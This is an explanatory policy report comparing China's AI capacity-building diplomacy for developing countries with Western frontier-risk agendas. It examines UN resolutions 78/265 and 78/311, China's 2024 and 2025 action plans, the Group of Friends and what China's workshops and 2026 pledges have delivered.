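# AI capacity building and frontier risk in negotiations between China and the West

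## What do "capacity building" and "frontier risk" mean in AI diplomacy?

AI capacity building means helping a country use, build and govern artificial intelligence itself, through training, computing power, data, models and regulatory skill. Since October 2023, China has made such help for developing countries the centre of its AI diplomacy. Western governments, at first led by Britain, brought frontier risk to international talks, meaning the harm that the most advanced AI systems could do on a very large scale. They no longer agree on how much weight it deserves. Both subjects now come up at the same meetings and often in the same documents, and governments differ over which should come first.

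### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 may look modest three years later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signed by 28 countries and the European Union, describes frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and includes some narrower systems with harmful abilities. Catastrophic risk is the danger of harm on a very large scale, for example from weapons built with AI's help or from AI systems that escape human control. The signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set no threshold for catastrophic harm and did not estimate its likelihood, so governments with different worries could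 sign the same text.

Frontier-risk controls are measures against that danger, such as testing before release, limits on training or release, and incident reporting. An early example came in November 2023, when British ministers told Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to build up the state's own ability to test AI systems. Its staff probe models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Such tests work as a control only if the developer or a government acts on a bad result, and the institute began without any legal power to stop a release.

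Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Few countries have much of it. Okolo and Raji (2026) report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, and that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access. The AI divide is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills and influence over AI. China is on the favoured side of much of this divide. By Okolo and Raji's figures, it holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents, compared with 14.2 per cent for the United States. It nonetheless counts itself part of the Global South, the loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

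A government short of compute can still build on models that others have trained. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished system, anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's consent. The developer cannot withdraw it after release. The London policy institute Chatham House (2026), in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, describes many countries as facing a hard choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Diffusion is the spread of models, compute and know-how to more countries and users, and open weights are one of its quickest channels. Export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring chips, models or know-how abroad, work against diffusion. The best known are the restrictions that the United States began placing on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

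Capacity building means deliberately spreading AI, usually with some training, and a single project can be quite modest. In 2024 the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat ran a first Workshop on AI Capacity Building in Shanghai. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, China's foreign minister, Wang (2024), told a UN meeting that nearly 40 countries had taken part and that the workshop had "produced good outcomes", but did not specify them. The term "capacity building" would also cover a national data centre or a shared open-weight model, which cost far more than a workshop and raise safety questions that a workshop does not.

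### The right to development

China's language on AI draws on an older dispute at the United Nations over whether development is a human right. Subedi's *Declaration on the Right to Development* recounts that the Senegalese jurist Keba M'baye proposed the idea in 1972. Newly independent states took it up during their campaign for a New International Economic Order, a set of demands for better terms of trade, more control over foreign companies and easier access to technology. On 4 December 1986 the General Assembly adopted a declaration on the right to development by 146 votes to one. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany, Japan, Israel and four Nordic countries abstained.

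Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's non-binding *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) entitles "every human person and all peoples" to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development". The right therefore belongs to both individuals and groups, an ambiguity that governments have argued over ever since. Under Articles 3 and 4, states have a duty to co-operate in removing obstacles to development, and the Assembly called international co-operation "essential" for giving developing countries the means to develop. Under Article 6, civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights deserve "equal attention", and the preamble adds that promoting some rights cannot justify denying others.

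The United States objected well before the vote. According to Marks (2004), in *The Human Right to Development*, the Reagan administration told the other governments when drafting started in 1981 that the text must not revive the New International Economic Order or entitle anyone to a transfer of resources. It held that donors should decide what aid to give. Marks considers that the drafters met these conditions insofar as they stayed with general principles and created no binding obligations, but the United States still voted no. It had some grounds for complaint, since Article 3 still asks states to promote "a new international economic order".

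Marks traces the American position to concerns that Republican and Democratic administrations shared. They believed that development comes from economic freedom and private enterprise, and they regarded economic and social rights as goals, not legal duties. They complained that nobody had settled what the right meant, and they did not want a human rights commission meddling in trade and finance, where Washington had more influence in other forums. Marks sees a general resistance to international regulation behind these concerns.

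The United States sometimes dropped its opposition to the right to development. It joined a consensus that affirmed the right at the Vienna human rights conference in 1993, and another in 1998 that set up a working group and an independent expert. In 2014 it voted no again. Ambassador Keith Harper, in the U.S. Mission Geneva's *Explanation of Vote* (2014), insisted that human rights are "held and enjoyed by individuals" and refused to consider a binding agreement. By December 2025 American diplomats were opposing much milder texts. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* records a vote of 181 to 2 on information technology for sustainable development, with only the United States and Argentina against.

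Beijing accepts the right to development and ranks it, with subsistence, above other human rights. In the State Council Information Office's *The Right to Development* (2016), the government called the two "the primary, basic human rights". It argued that until people have the goods they need to live, they will find every other right difficult or impossible to realise. As evidence, it cited China's own history, from foreign invasion and extreme poverty before 1949 to the 700 million people who, by its count, escaped poverty in more than thirty years of reform. In a 2021 white paper, the State Council again ranked rights and placed subsistence first.

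The claim that development comes first has force as a statement of what people need, but it is hard to defend as a reading of the 1986 text. "Equal attention" leaves little room for a primary right, and the governments at Vienna agreed that lack of development may not excuse the curtailment of other rights. The Chinese government has a stronger case when it assigns the right to countries as well as persons, since the Assembly called equality of opportunity for development "a prerogative both of nations and of individuals". This matters for AI because, if nations also hold the right, a government that cannot buy advanced chips can present the refusal as a wrong done to its people rather than only a lost purchase.

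### Two weeks in the autumn of 2023

China brought the development agenda into AI diplomacy on 18 October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, without citing the 1986 Declaration, and asks that AI always remain under human control.

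Two weeks later, on 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on frontier risk at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as the first of its kind, with the aim of finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The United States and China attended, as did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In a joint declaration, the participants stated that developers of unusually powerful systems bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and evaluation. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to them, while allowing that national approaches might differ. They did not agree to any limits on training or release. The most tangible results were the testing institute and a scientific report on frontier AI led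 by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

China's delegates used the summit to press the case Xi had made in Beijing. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI, and asked for the technology to be available on open-source terms (Coulter, Sandle and James, Reuters). According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), by the state news agency Xinhua, the delegation promoted the new Initiative and sought more representation for developing countries. In the declaration's one passage on the matter, the participants welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building".

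Neither agenda therefore belonged to only one side. China endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm, and the United States and Britain endorsed capacity building. The two sides differed in how much weight they gave each agenda and where they preferred to discuss them. China has since taken its agenda to the UN and to a new Shanghai body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), while the UN has opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to all its members. AI has also entered the UN's human rights work. *Ensuring Development for All* (Farge and Bochnakian, 2025) reports that the UN's expert body on the right to development took up the subject in October 2025.

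### Competition and exchange

Two questions follow. Does the emphasis on development and diffusion compete with controls on catastrophic risk? And could governments exchange one for the other?

Capacity building and frontier risk compete most visibly for attention in talks. A summit lasts a few days and a communiqué runs a few pages, so a paragraph on data centres for Africa may displace one on testing. Capacity building can also be crowded out. Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate AI governance and often sideline the priorities of developing countries, and the single passage on capacity building at Bletchley is consistent with their argument.

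The practical effects of capacity building depend on what it spreads. Teaching officials to regulate AI helps more governments catch dangerous systems. Releasing the weights of a very capable model lets anyone with enough compute use it, including people who mean harm, and no regulator can undo the release. Most projects probably fall somewhere between these two, and the disagreement is over how dangerous the shared models are and how much protection the local skills provide.

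Governments can also use either agenda against their rivals. Wang told the UN meeting that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony". A rule that slows the spread of chips or models can look to Beijing like a way to preserve an American lead, while Chinese open-weight models and training programmes can look to Washington like a way to gather clients. Chatham House already describes two groupings, WAICO on the Chinese side and Pax Silica, a US-led alignment on AI supply chains. Such mutual suspicion may cause a sound safety measure or a useful aid project to fail because of who proposed it.

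These forms of competition may not occur together. Diplomats may fight over a paragraph while the projects themselves do no harm, or agree on friendly language while a dangerous model spreads.

The idea of an exchange rests on issue linkage, which means negotiating two issues together so that each side's gains on one make up for its concessions on the other. The usual proposal is benefit sharing, in which countries would receive access to AI, compute or revenue, sometimes in return for accepting rules. It is not obvious who would compensate whom. Most developing countries train no frontier models, so their promise to test such models would restrain little for now. The controls that matter most would bind companies in the United States and China.

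In the dispute over the 1986 Declaration, the American administrations that Marks studied rejected an entitlement to aid and kept the donor's freedom to refuse it, which also leaves the donor free to set conditions. The administration in office in December 2025 was less favourable to aid in general; its delegate spoke of a "perverse donor–recipient industrial complex". But if, as China holds, every country already has an equal right to develop and use AI, then requiring poor countries to accept safety rules in return for access puts a condition on something they are owed.

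## What do China's UN resolution, Action Plan and Group of Friends propose?

China first claimed an equal right to AI for all countries in a document it wrote alone. Over the next two years its diplomats made the idea part of a General Assembly resolution, a programme of aid, an informal grouping at the UN and a longer plan for AI governance. The claim was weaker in texts that other governments helped write, so comparing the texts shows what China could get others to accept and what it proposed only in its own name.

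### Equal rights, as China first put it

In the fourth paragraph of its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that every country should have the same right to AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". The right belongs to countries here, whereas the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development started from persons and peoples. "Social system" is a diplomat's term for a country's political and economic order, so the paragraph means that nobody may exclude a country because of its form of government.

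Such a right could require other governments to stop obstructing a country's access to AI, or to help it gain access. The ministry was specific about obstruction. It opposed "exclusive groups" formed to hold other countries back, and the disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", the phrase Beijing commonly uses for American sanctions. It was much vaguer about help, calling in the last paragraph for cooperation with developing countries and assistance to them without specifying who should give how much. A duty to stop obstructing access would fall mostly on the United States, but a duty to help would also fall on China.

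The Initiative also addresses the dangers of AI. Its preamble puts "equal emphasis on development and security", and the ministry called for testing based on risk levels, for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for joint efforts to keep terrorists and organised criminals from misusing the technology. It also wanted AI available to the public on open-source terms. It did not explain how to reconcile open release with preventing misuse, although anyone, including terrorists, can download an open-weight model.

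### Resolution 78/311

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's text as resolution 78/311 without a vote, since no delegation asked for one. The UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists 28 original sponsors, including Zambia, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Cuba and Iran, but no Western country. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan then joined as additional sponsors. Wang Yi later gave the total number of sponsors as 143. India, Mexico and Argentina are not listed as sponsors, but they did not block adoption.

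*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has a long preamble and fifteen numbered paragraphs, none of them binding. In the first numbered paragraph, the Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divide. The main practical provision is paragraph 5, in which the Assembly encouraged developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so" to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. The quoted phrase includes China without naming it. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session on the difficulties that developing countries face.

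China's phrase "equal rights" did not make it into the final resolution. According to its preamble, member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in the design, development and use of AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights and promoting innovation". An opportunity is weaker than a right, since a country can have the opportunity to buy a system it cannot afford, and the reference to intellectual property protects the companies that own the technology. Chinese diplomats kept the stronger language for their own speeches. Nearly three months after the resolution, Wang spoke of "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules".

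Paragraph 6 drew the most attention. In it, the Assembly called for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" that extends "across the life cycle of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". According to the preamble, the life cycle runs from pre-design to decommissioning and includes sale and procurement, so the clause does cover trade. The preamble also describes safe, secure and trustworthy systems as, among other things, reliable, explainable and respectful of human rights and international law. Without the restriction to such systems, the clause would condemn most export controls, which discriminate between buyers by design.

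The qualifying words let a government defend blocking a sale by arguing that the buyer would use the system to abuse people's rights, or that the system is not safe enough to sell. The Assembly named nobody to judge such an argument. It also referred only to AI systems, not to chips. Chips are arguably part of the life cycle of the models trained on them, but a government that restricts chips could dispute this.

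Some readings of paragraph 6 omit the qualification about safe, secure and trustworthy systems. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation* (Correa, 2024), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries in Geneva, quotes the paragraph but stops before those words. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, also read the paragraph broadly. On the day of adoption, he cited its language on an inclusive business environment to oppose a proposed US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI and chips, according to AP's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

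A line in the preamble may have the same target. The Assembly noted "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder the development of AI and global cooperation, but it did not specify any such actions. China regards unilateral sanctions as unlawful and can read the line as a criticism of them, while the United States considers its own controls lawful and can read it as a truism or a complaint about another country. The 2023 Initiative had explicitly criticized "unilateral coercive measures", so the vaguer wording looks like a concession to win American support, although the negotiators may have had other reasons for it.

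#### Technology, open models and armies

Resolution 78/311 mentions technology transfer twice, once in the preamble and once in paragraph 5, each time with the words "on mutually agreed terms". The owner of a technology may therefore charge for it, attach conditions or decline to share it, and a developing country cannot use the resolution to claim anyone's model or chip designs. The resolution creates no entitlement to resources, in line with the Reagan administration's insistence in the 1980s that the right to development must not create one.

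The resolution is more balanced on open models than the Initiative. In the preamble, the Assembly noted that open-source software, open models and open data help to spread the benefits of AI, and mentioned "the potential risks" in the same sentence. Paragraph 7 encourages governments to weigh benefits and risks when they scale up open-source AI. The Assembly did not describe the risks or suggest how to measure them, so the clause does not help a ministry decide whether a particular model is safe to release. Correa did not address this gap and called the passage crucial, because open models can be essential for developing countries that want to build capacity.

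The Assembly also confined the resolution to the non-military domain, stating that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. The United States had done the same in its own resolution in March. FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution* quotes an unnamed American official who called that exclusion "a purposeful choice" in pursuit of consensus. Fu told reporters that the military side mattered too and pointed to the talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The exclusion leaves out state weapons programmes, which account for a good part of what people fear from AI. A criminal using a civilian model to design a pathogen would still fall within the resolution's scope, but the Assembly did not address that danger. It warned only in general terms that "improper or malicious" uses of AI, for instance without adequate safeguards, "could pose potential risks and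 challenges".

### The American resolution and the American vote

The United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, which members adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024. *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports that China became a co-sponsor at the last minute. The March resolution, reproduced in AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), overlaps a good deal with the China-backed resolution of July. Both open by resolving to bridge the AI divide, use the phrase "mutually agreed terms" and express similar caution about open-source systems. Much of paragraph 4 of the March text concerns help for developing countries, including access to data and compute.

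The two resolutions differ in what they ask governments to do about risk. In March the Assembly encouraged them to identify, test for and mitigate risks before AI systems are deployed. It also encouraged ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents after release, and mentioned physical security, risk monitoring and labels for AI-generated content. It called on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. Resolution 78/311, adopted in July, contains none of these measures and mentions "testing" only once, as a stage in the AI life cycle. Correa says it calls for "robust frameworks" against misuse such as cyberattacks, but the adopted text has no such paragraph.

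The gap between the two resolutions is smaller than it looks. The Assembly reaffirmed its March resolution in the July preamble, so the earlier recommendations still stand. The March resolution also only encouraged its measures, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, and neither resolution required governments to test anything. Fu fairly described the two as complementary, calling the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity building.

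Explaining why the United States joined, Nate Evans, the spokesperson for the US mission, told AP that negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to "further the vision and approach the US set out in March". He said American diplomats had worked to strengthen it so that it reaffirmed safe, secure and trustworthy AI and respect for human rights. The text supports his account, since the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" qualifies paragraph 6 and human rights appear in several places.

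The Biden administration also had little room to object to the subject. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2024) had praised the March resolution for addressing "the priorities of many developing countries", and named capacity building first among them. A vote against a second resolution on the same topic would have been hard to explain to the governments that Washington had spent months courting. Joining also required little of the United States. Bloomberg called the July resolution "largely symbolic" and said its importance lay in the contest between the two countries to write the rules. The Biden administration joined the consensus, but its successor has since voted against milder texts on technology and development.

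### The 2024 Action Plan

China announced its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All on 25 September 2024, at a meeting in New York that it hosted with Zambia. No other government had to approve the wording. Geopolitechs' newsletter *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* includes the full text and the foreign ministry's explanation, which presents the plan as a way to bridge the AI divide in areas that the Global South especially cares about. The plan lists five visions and ten actions.

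The first vision is infrastructure, with better-connected AI and digital networks that let the Global South "truly access AI". The second is the use of AI across the economy, in factories, farming, the green transition and biodiversity protection. The third covers AI in schools, exchanges of specialists, wider public understanding of AI, and protection for the digital rights of women and children. The fourth covers the lawful flow of data across borders, possibly a global data-sharing platform, privacy, and the removal of racism and other bias from data sets. The fifth is safe, reliable and controllable AI.

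The ten actions are what China itself offers to do:

1. Develop AI infrastructure and build joint laboratories with other countries.
2. Cooperate on the development of models and their use in poverty reduction, health care, agriculture, education and manufacturing, and on the AI supply chain.
3. Apply AI to green development, climate change and biodiversity.
4. Set up an international platform for cooperation on capacity building, through which Chinese companies would share practices and build open-source communities "in a responsible manner".
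5. Run short and medium-term training programmes for developing countries and share teaching materials.
6. Expand cooperation on human resources, with ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.
7. Spread AI literacy among the public, online and offline, with a focus on women and children.
8. Develop language and data resources, and work against racial, algorithmic and cultural discrimination.
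9. Improve data infrastructure and promote the fair use of global data.
10. Coordinate AI strategies, exchange policies, and share practices in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation.

In the original text, China writes that it "is ready to" act in eight of the ten items and that it "will" act only in the fifth and sixth. Only the sixth, on holding ten workshops, has a number and a date. The plan contains no budget, no quantity of compute and no list of recipient countries, so it is hard to judge whether China has kept any part of it other than the workshop pledge.

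In the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, argues that infrastructure comes first because many low- and middle-income countries lack it and nothing else works without it. Zeng also argues that training matters because each country should be able to develop original AI, and that training data must come from local sources if a system is to serve a region well. This is a reasonable account of what a poor country needs, which makes it more disappointing that the plan commits to little on infrastructure and is firmest about seminars, which cost least.

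#### The vision on safety

Zeng calls safety and governance "vital components" of capacity building, and the fifth vision contains some substantive proposals. China supports global frameworks for assessing AI risk, under the UN, that take developing countries' interests into account. It wants these frameworks to be interoperable, so that one country's assessment makes sense in another. It also proposes joint risk assessment of AI research and applications, and better technologies and policies for dealing with the risks.

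Under the matching action, the tenth, China would only share its practices in testing, certification and regulation and exchange views on policy. This could be the most useful item on the list for a ministry buying an AI system for its hospitals, because few developing countries have people who can check what a vendor sells them. But none of the ten actions provides for the joint risk assessment that the vision describes.

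Neither list includes frontier-risk controls, such as testing before release, limits on training or release, or a duty to report incidents. The lists also omit biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, although Wang said in a speech the same day that AI in China would remain "always under human control". China made no commitments about its own developers, whose models the plan would help to spread. These omissions seem at odds with China's insistence, in the same speech, that AI governance should be comprehensive and not selective, though they can be defended on the grounds that a plan to help countries with little AI need not regulate leading AI companies.

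### The Group of Friends

Wang used that speech to propose a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal set of member states that want to keep a shared interest on the agenda. Its members usually work through their missions in New York, holding briefings and sometimes preparing common positions. It has no treaty or powers over anyone and does not need the Assembly's approval, so it is quick to set up. WAICO, by contrast, has a founding agreement.

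China and Zambia convened the first meeting of the Group of Friends on 3 December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* lists the United States, France, Britain, Russia, Brazil, Egypt and Ethiopia among them. The official record is the United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). In opening remarks as co-chair, Ambassador Fu said that good AI development needs "robust security guardrails", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024).

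It is difficult to say which countries have joined the Group, because Chinese accounts of its meetings give the number that attended but do not list members. Attending an open meeting does not commit a government to anything, and an American or British diplomat may have come either to support the project or to monitor it. Only the two co-chairs have a clear role. When the Group met again in May 2025, CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reported representatives of more than 70 countries and again named France, Russia and Brazil. It did not name the United States or Britain, but it named only a selection of countries, so they may still have attended.

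At that second gathering, Fu (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that China and Zambia had sent questionnaires to the wider UN membership and to international organisations in April, asking what they expected of the Group. Fu reported "a lot of feedback" and promised regular activities in response, but did not describe the answers. Fu also said that China had held two seminars since the 2024 resolution, in Beijing and Shanghai, for more than 180 participants from over 40 countries.

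A year later, on 5 May 2026, the Group met at UN headquarters. *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the theme was AI in engineering and that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, backed AI governance within the UN framework. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports more than 120 representatives, a figure that can't be compared with the earlier counts of countries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, also spoke.

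Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, gave the Group's own tally at this meeting of four open meetings and three workshops in China. The workshops had brought together "nearly 200 representatives from member states". In May 2025 the figure was over 180 participants at two seminars. Either the third workshop was very small or the two figures were counted differently, and Fu did not say which. Fu announced another workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, in Zhejiang at the end of May, co-hosted with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

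This is a modest record for a body that CGTN said had become "an important force" in AI governance, but the Group may be useful in other ways. Fu wanted it to promote open-source AI and cooperation on computing power, and to help advance the UN's new Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue, so that AI would not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". In that role, the Group is a place to prepare common positions before UN talks, and the number of people it has trained matters less.

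### What the 2025 plan added

On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai published a longer document, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It is addressed to all governments, companies and researchers, whereas the ten actions of 2024 were offers from China. The preamble calls AI "an international public good" that brings "unprecedented opportunities" as well as "unprecedented risks and challenges".

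On development, the 2025 plan is more concrete about hardware. Point 4 calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, computing power and data centres, and for common standards for computing power. Point 12 puts cooperation on capacity building "high on the agenda of global AI governance" and encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure and laboratories with developing countries, run training and match buyers with suppliers. China had made itself the donor in 2024, but now it wanted the United States and others to contribute too. Two months later it added an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, also on using AI for economic and social development. None of these texts requests a specific sum of money.

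Point 5 goes further than before in promoting openness. It calls for cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and compatible products up and down the supply chain. It also calls for technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and it limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The limit is a concession that governments may withhold some technology, which is also the premise of American export controls, and it leaves each government to decide what is sensitive.

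Point 10, on safety, is the fullest statement on risk in any of these Chinese texts. It proposes timely risk assessment, a system for testing and evaluating AI, and different rules for different levels of risk. It also proposes that countries share information about AI safety threats and develop an emergency response to them, which is closer to incident reporting than anything in the 2024 plan. It calls for research on interpretability, meaning methods for understanding how a model reaches its outputs. Point 12 proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that one country could accept another's test results. This would spare a small regulator the cost of repeating the tests, but leave it dependent on the judgment of the few countries able to run them, including China.

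The ministry still set no threshold at which a developer would have to stop, and did not say what counts as an incident or who would receive incident reports. It referred further discussion to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the plan supports in point 11.

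## What has China's AI capacity-building programme delivered?

China's most concrete promise in the 2024 Action Plan was to hold ten AI workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Workshops are only a small part of what developing countries receive from China. Chinese companies also supply chips and models directly, and Xi Jinping made larger promises in July 2026.

### Ten workshops by the end of 2025

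According to the Foreign Ministry's numbering, China had held only three workshops by the deadline. The first took place three weeks before Wang announced the pledge, so China had delivered two of the promised ten, or three if the first is generously included.

China and the UN co-hosted the first workshop in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the opening, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China and UN collaborate on AI capacity building at Shanghai workshop* (2024). In a video speech, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma, promised participants lectures on AI trends, industrial uses and governance, along with seminars, site visits and conversations with business leaders (*Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*, 2024).

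The second workshop ran for six days in May 2025 at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China Daily (2025) reported 37 representatives from 35 developing countries, which is consistent with the "nearly 40 countries and regional organizations" in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The third opened on 20 October 2025 at East China Normal University in Shanghai, with officials from just over 20 countries, according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025).

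Other Chinese bodies run similar courses, and the pledge did not specify who would run its "workshops and seminars". Harbin Institute of Technology taught about 20 people from eight countries for 15 days at its Shenzhen campus, in response to a call from the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry also hosted a two-week course in Shanghai for 21 participants from 12 countries in April 2026, after the deadline. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance helped with that course and describes it in *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026).

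Some reports may describe the same event under different names. *AI for all* (Bi, 2025) describes a workshop on 23 October 2025, linked to the UN's industrial development agency, at which officials from Indonesia, Egypt, Zambia, Brazil and other countries visited an AI institute in Shanghai. It fell in the same week as the ministry's third workshop and may have been a site visit for the same delegates.

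China may have reached its target of ten events if every university course for foreign officials counts. A list of ten events with dates and hosts would settle the question. In May 2026, four months after the deadline, Ambassador Fu counted three workshops in China in an address to the Group of Friends and did not mention the target.

The third workshop was small, which would explain why Fu's running total barely rose between 2025 and 2026. Only 37 of those at Tsinghua were representatives, so if China Daily and Fu used the same definition, most of the people trained in the series seem to have attended the first workshop.

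The ministry has continued the workshops at about the same size. The first, in 2024, drew nearly 40 countries. Representatives from 37 countries attended a workshop of discussions and site visits at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, according to *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

A week like this can introduce an official to the subject and to counterparts in other ministries, which is of some use to a government where nobody has worked on AI policy before. It is too short to teach anyone to run a data centre or test a model for dangerous abilities. The site visits and business meetings also introduce the guests to Chinese suppliers, which may suit both sides.

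The praise at these events is poor evidence of their value. Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, called the Tsinghua workshop "extremely significant", but said so at the opening ceremony, before the teaching, and Zambia co-chairs the Group of Friends with China. Better evidence would be whether participants' governments wrote a rule, built a data set or hired a specialist in the following year. The ministry's notices on the second and third workshops cover little beyond attendance and speeches, and do not mention cost.

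### The October 2026 Progress Report

China released a Progress Report on the Action Plan at the Global Governance Forum, held in Xiong'an from 23 to 25 October 2026. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it a systematic review of two years of results, experience and cases, as Li and Xie (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state-run China News Service. Guo said that China had kept its word and taken major, practical steps, but gave no figures for workshops, trainees, projects, countries or funding.

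Guo did provide a standard. In the spokesperson's summary, access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal, and China should supply models, data and training together, according to what recipients need. Assistant foreign minister Liu Bin had made the same point at Peking University in September, telling participants that capacity building should help developing countries acquire the underlying capabilities for autonomous development, and that "unilateral provision" was not the key to it.

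The English version of Guo's remarks goes further than the Chinese. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports Guo as saying that every country has "the right to possess the foundational capabilities" it needs to develop AI on its own. In the Chinese text that Li and Xie published, Guo said only that all countries *should obtain* (应获得) those capabilities. Like the equal rights in the 2023 Initiative, a right to these capabilities could imply a duty to help, which would fall partly on China.

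Either way, the programme faces a demanding standard. Meeting it would take local engineers, local data, reliable computing power and enough public money to sustain all three. Sending one official to Beijing for a week provides none of these.

Beijing has published examples of larger projects. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, released ten case studies of international AI cooperation, its third annual collection. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the commission said the new cases covered more countries and more kinds of use than before. Case studies can show that a project works somewhere, but the commission chose these ten and is unlikely to have included a failure.

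### Xi's pledges of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, announced three things that China would do for developing countries over the next five years:

- provide 5,000 "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs";
- develop AI application cooperation centres with six groupings of countries: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in South-East Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, BRICS, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization;
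- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-powered weather-warning system.

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. Spread evenly over the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, that is seven or eight people per country per year, or 37 over the whole period. Eight officials a year could change how a small ministry in Samoa works but would make little difference in Nigeria.

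A thousand places a year would still be a large increase on the ministry's workshops. China would need 27 workshops the size of the Tsinghua event to fill them, about one every two weeks. The government could fill them by running more workshops or by counting courses that universities and other ministries already run. Xi did not say the places would be additional.

Xi also did not say how long each place lasts, which matters more than the number of places. If each is a week long, 5,000 places amount to roughly the time 24 people would spend on four years of full-time study. Two-week courses like the one in April 2026 would double that. Half as many places on one-year master's courses would provide far more training.

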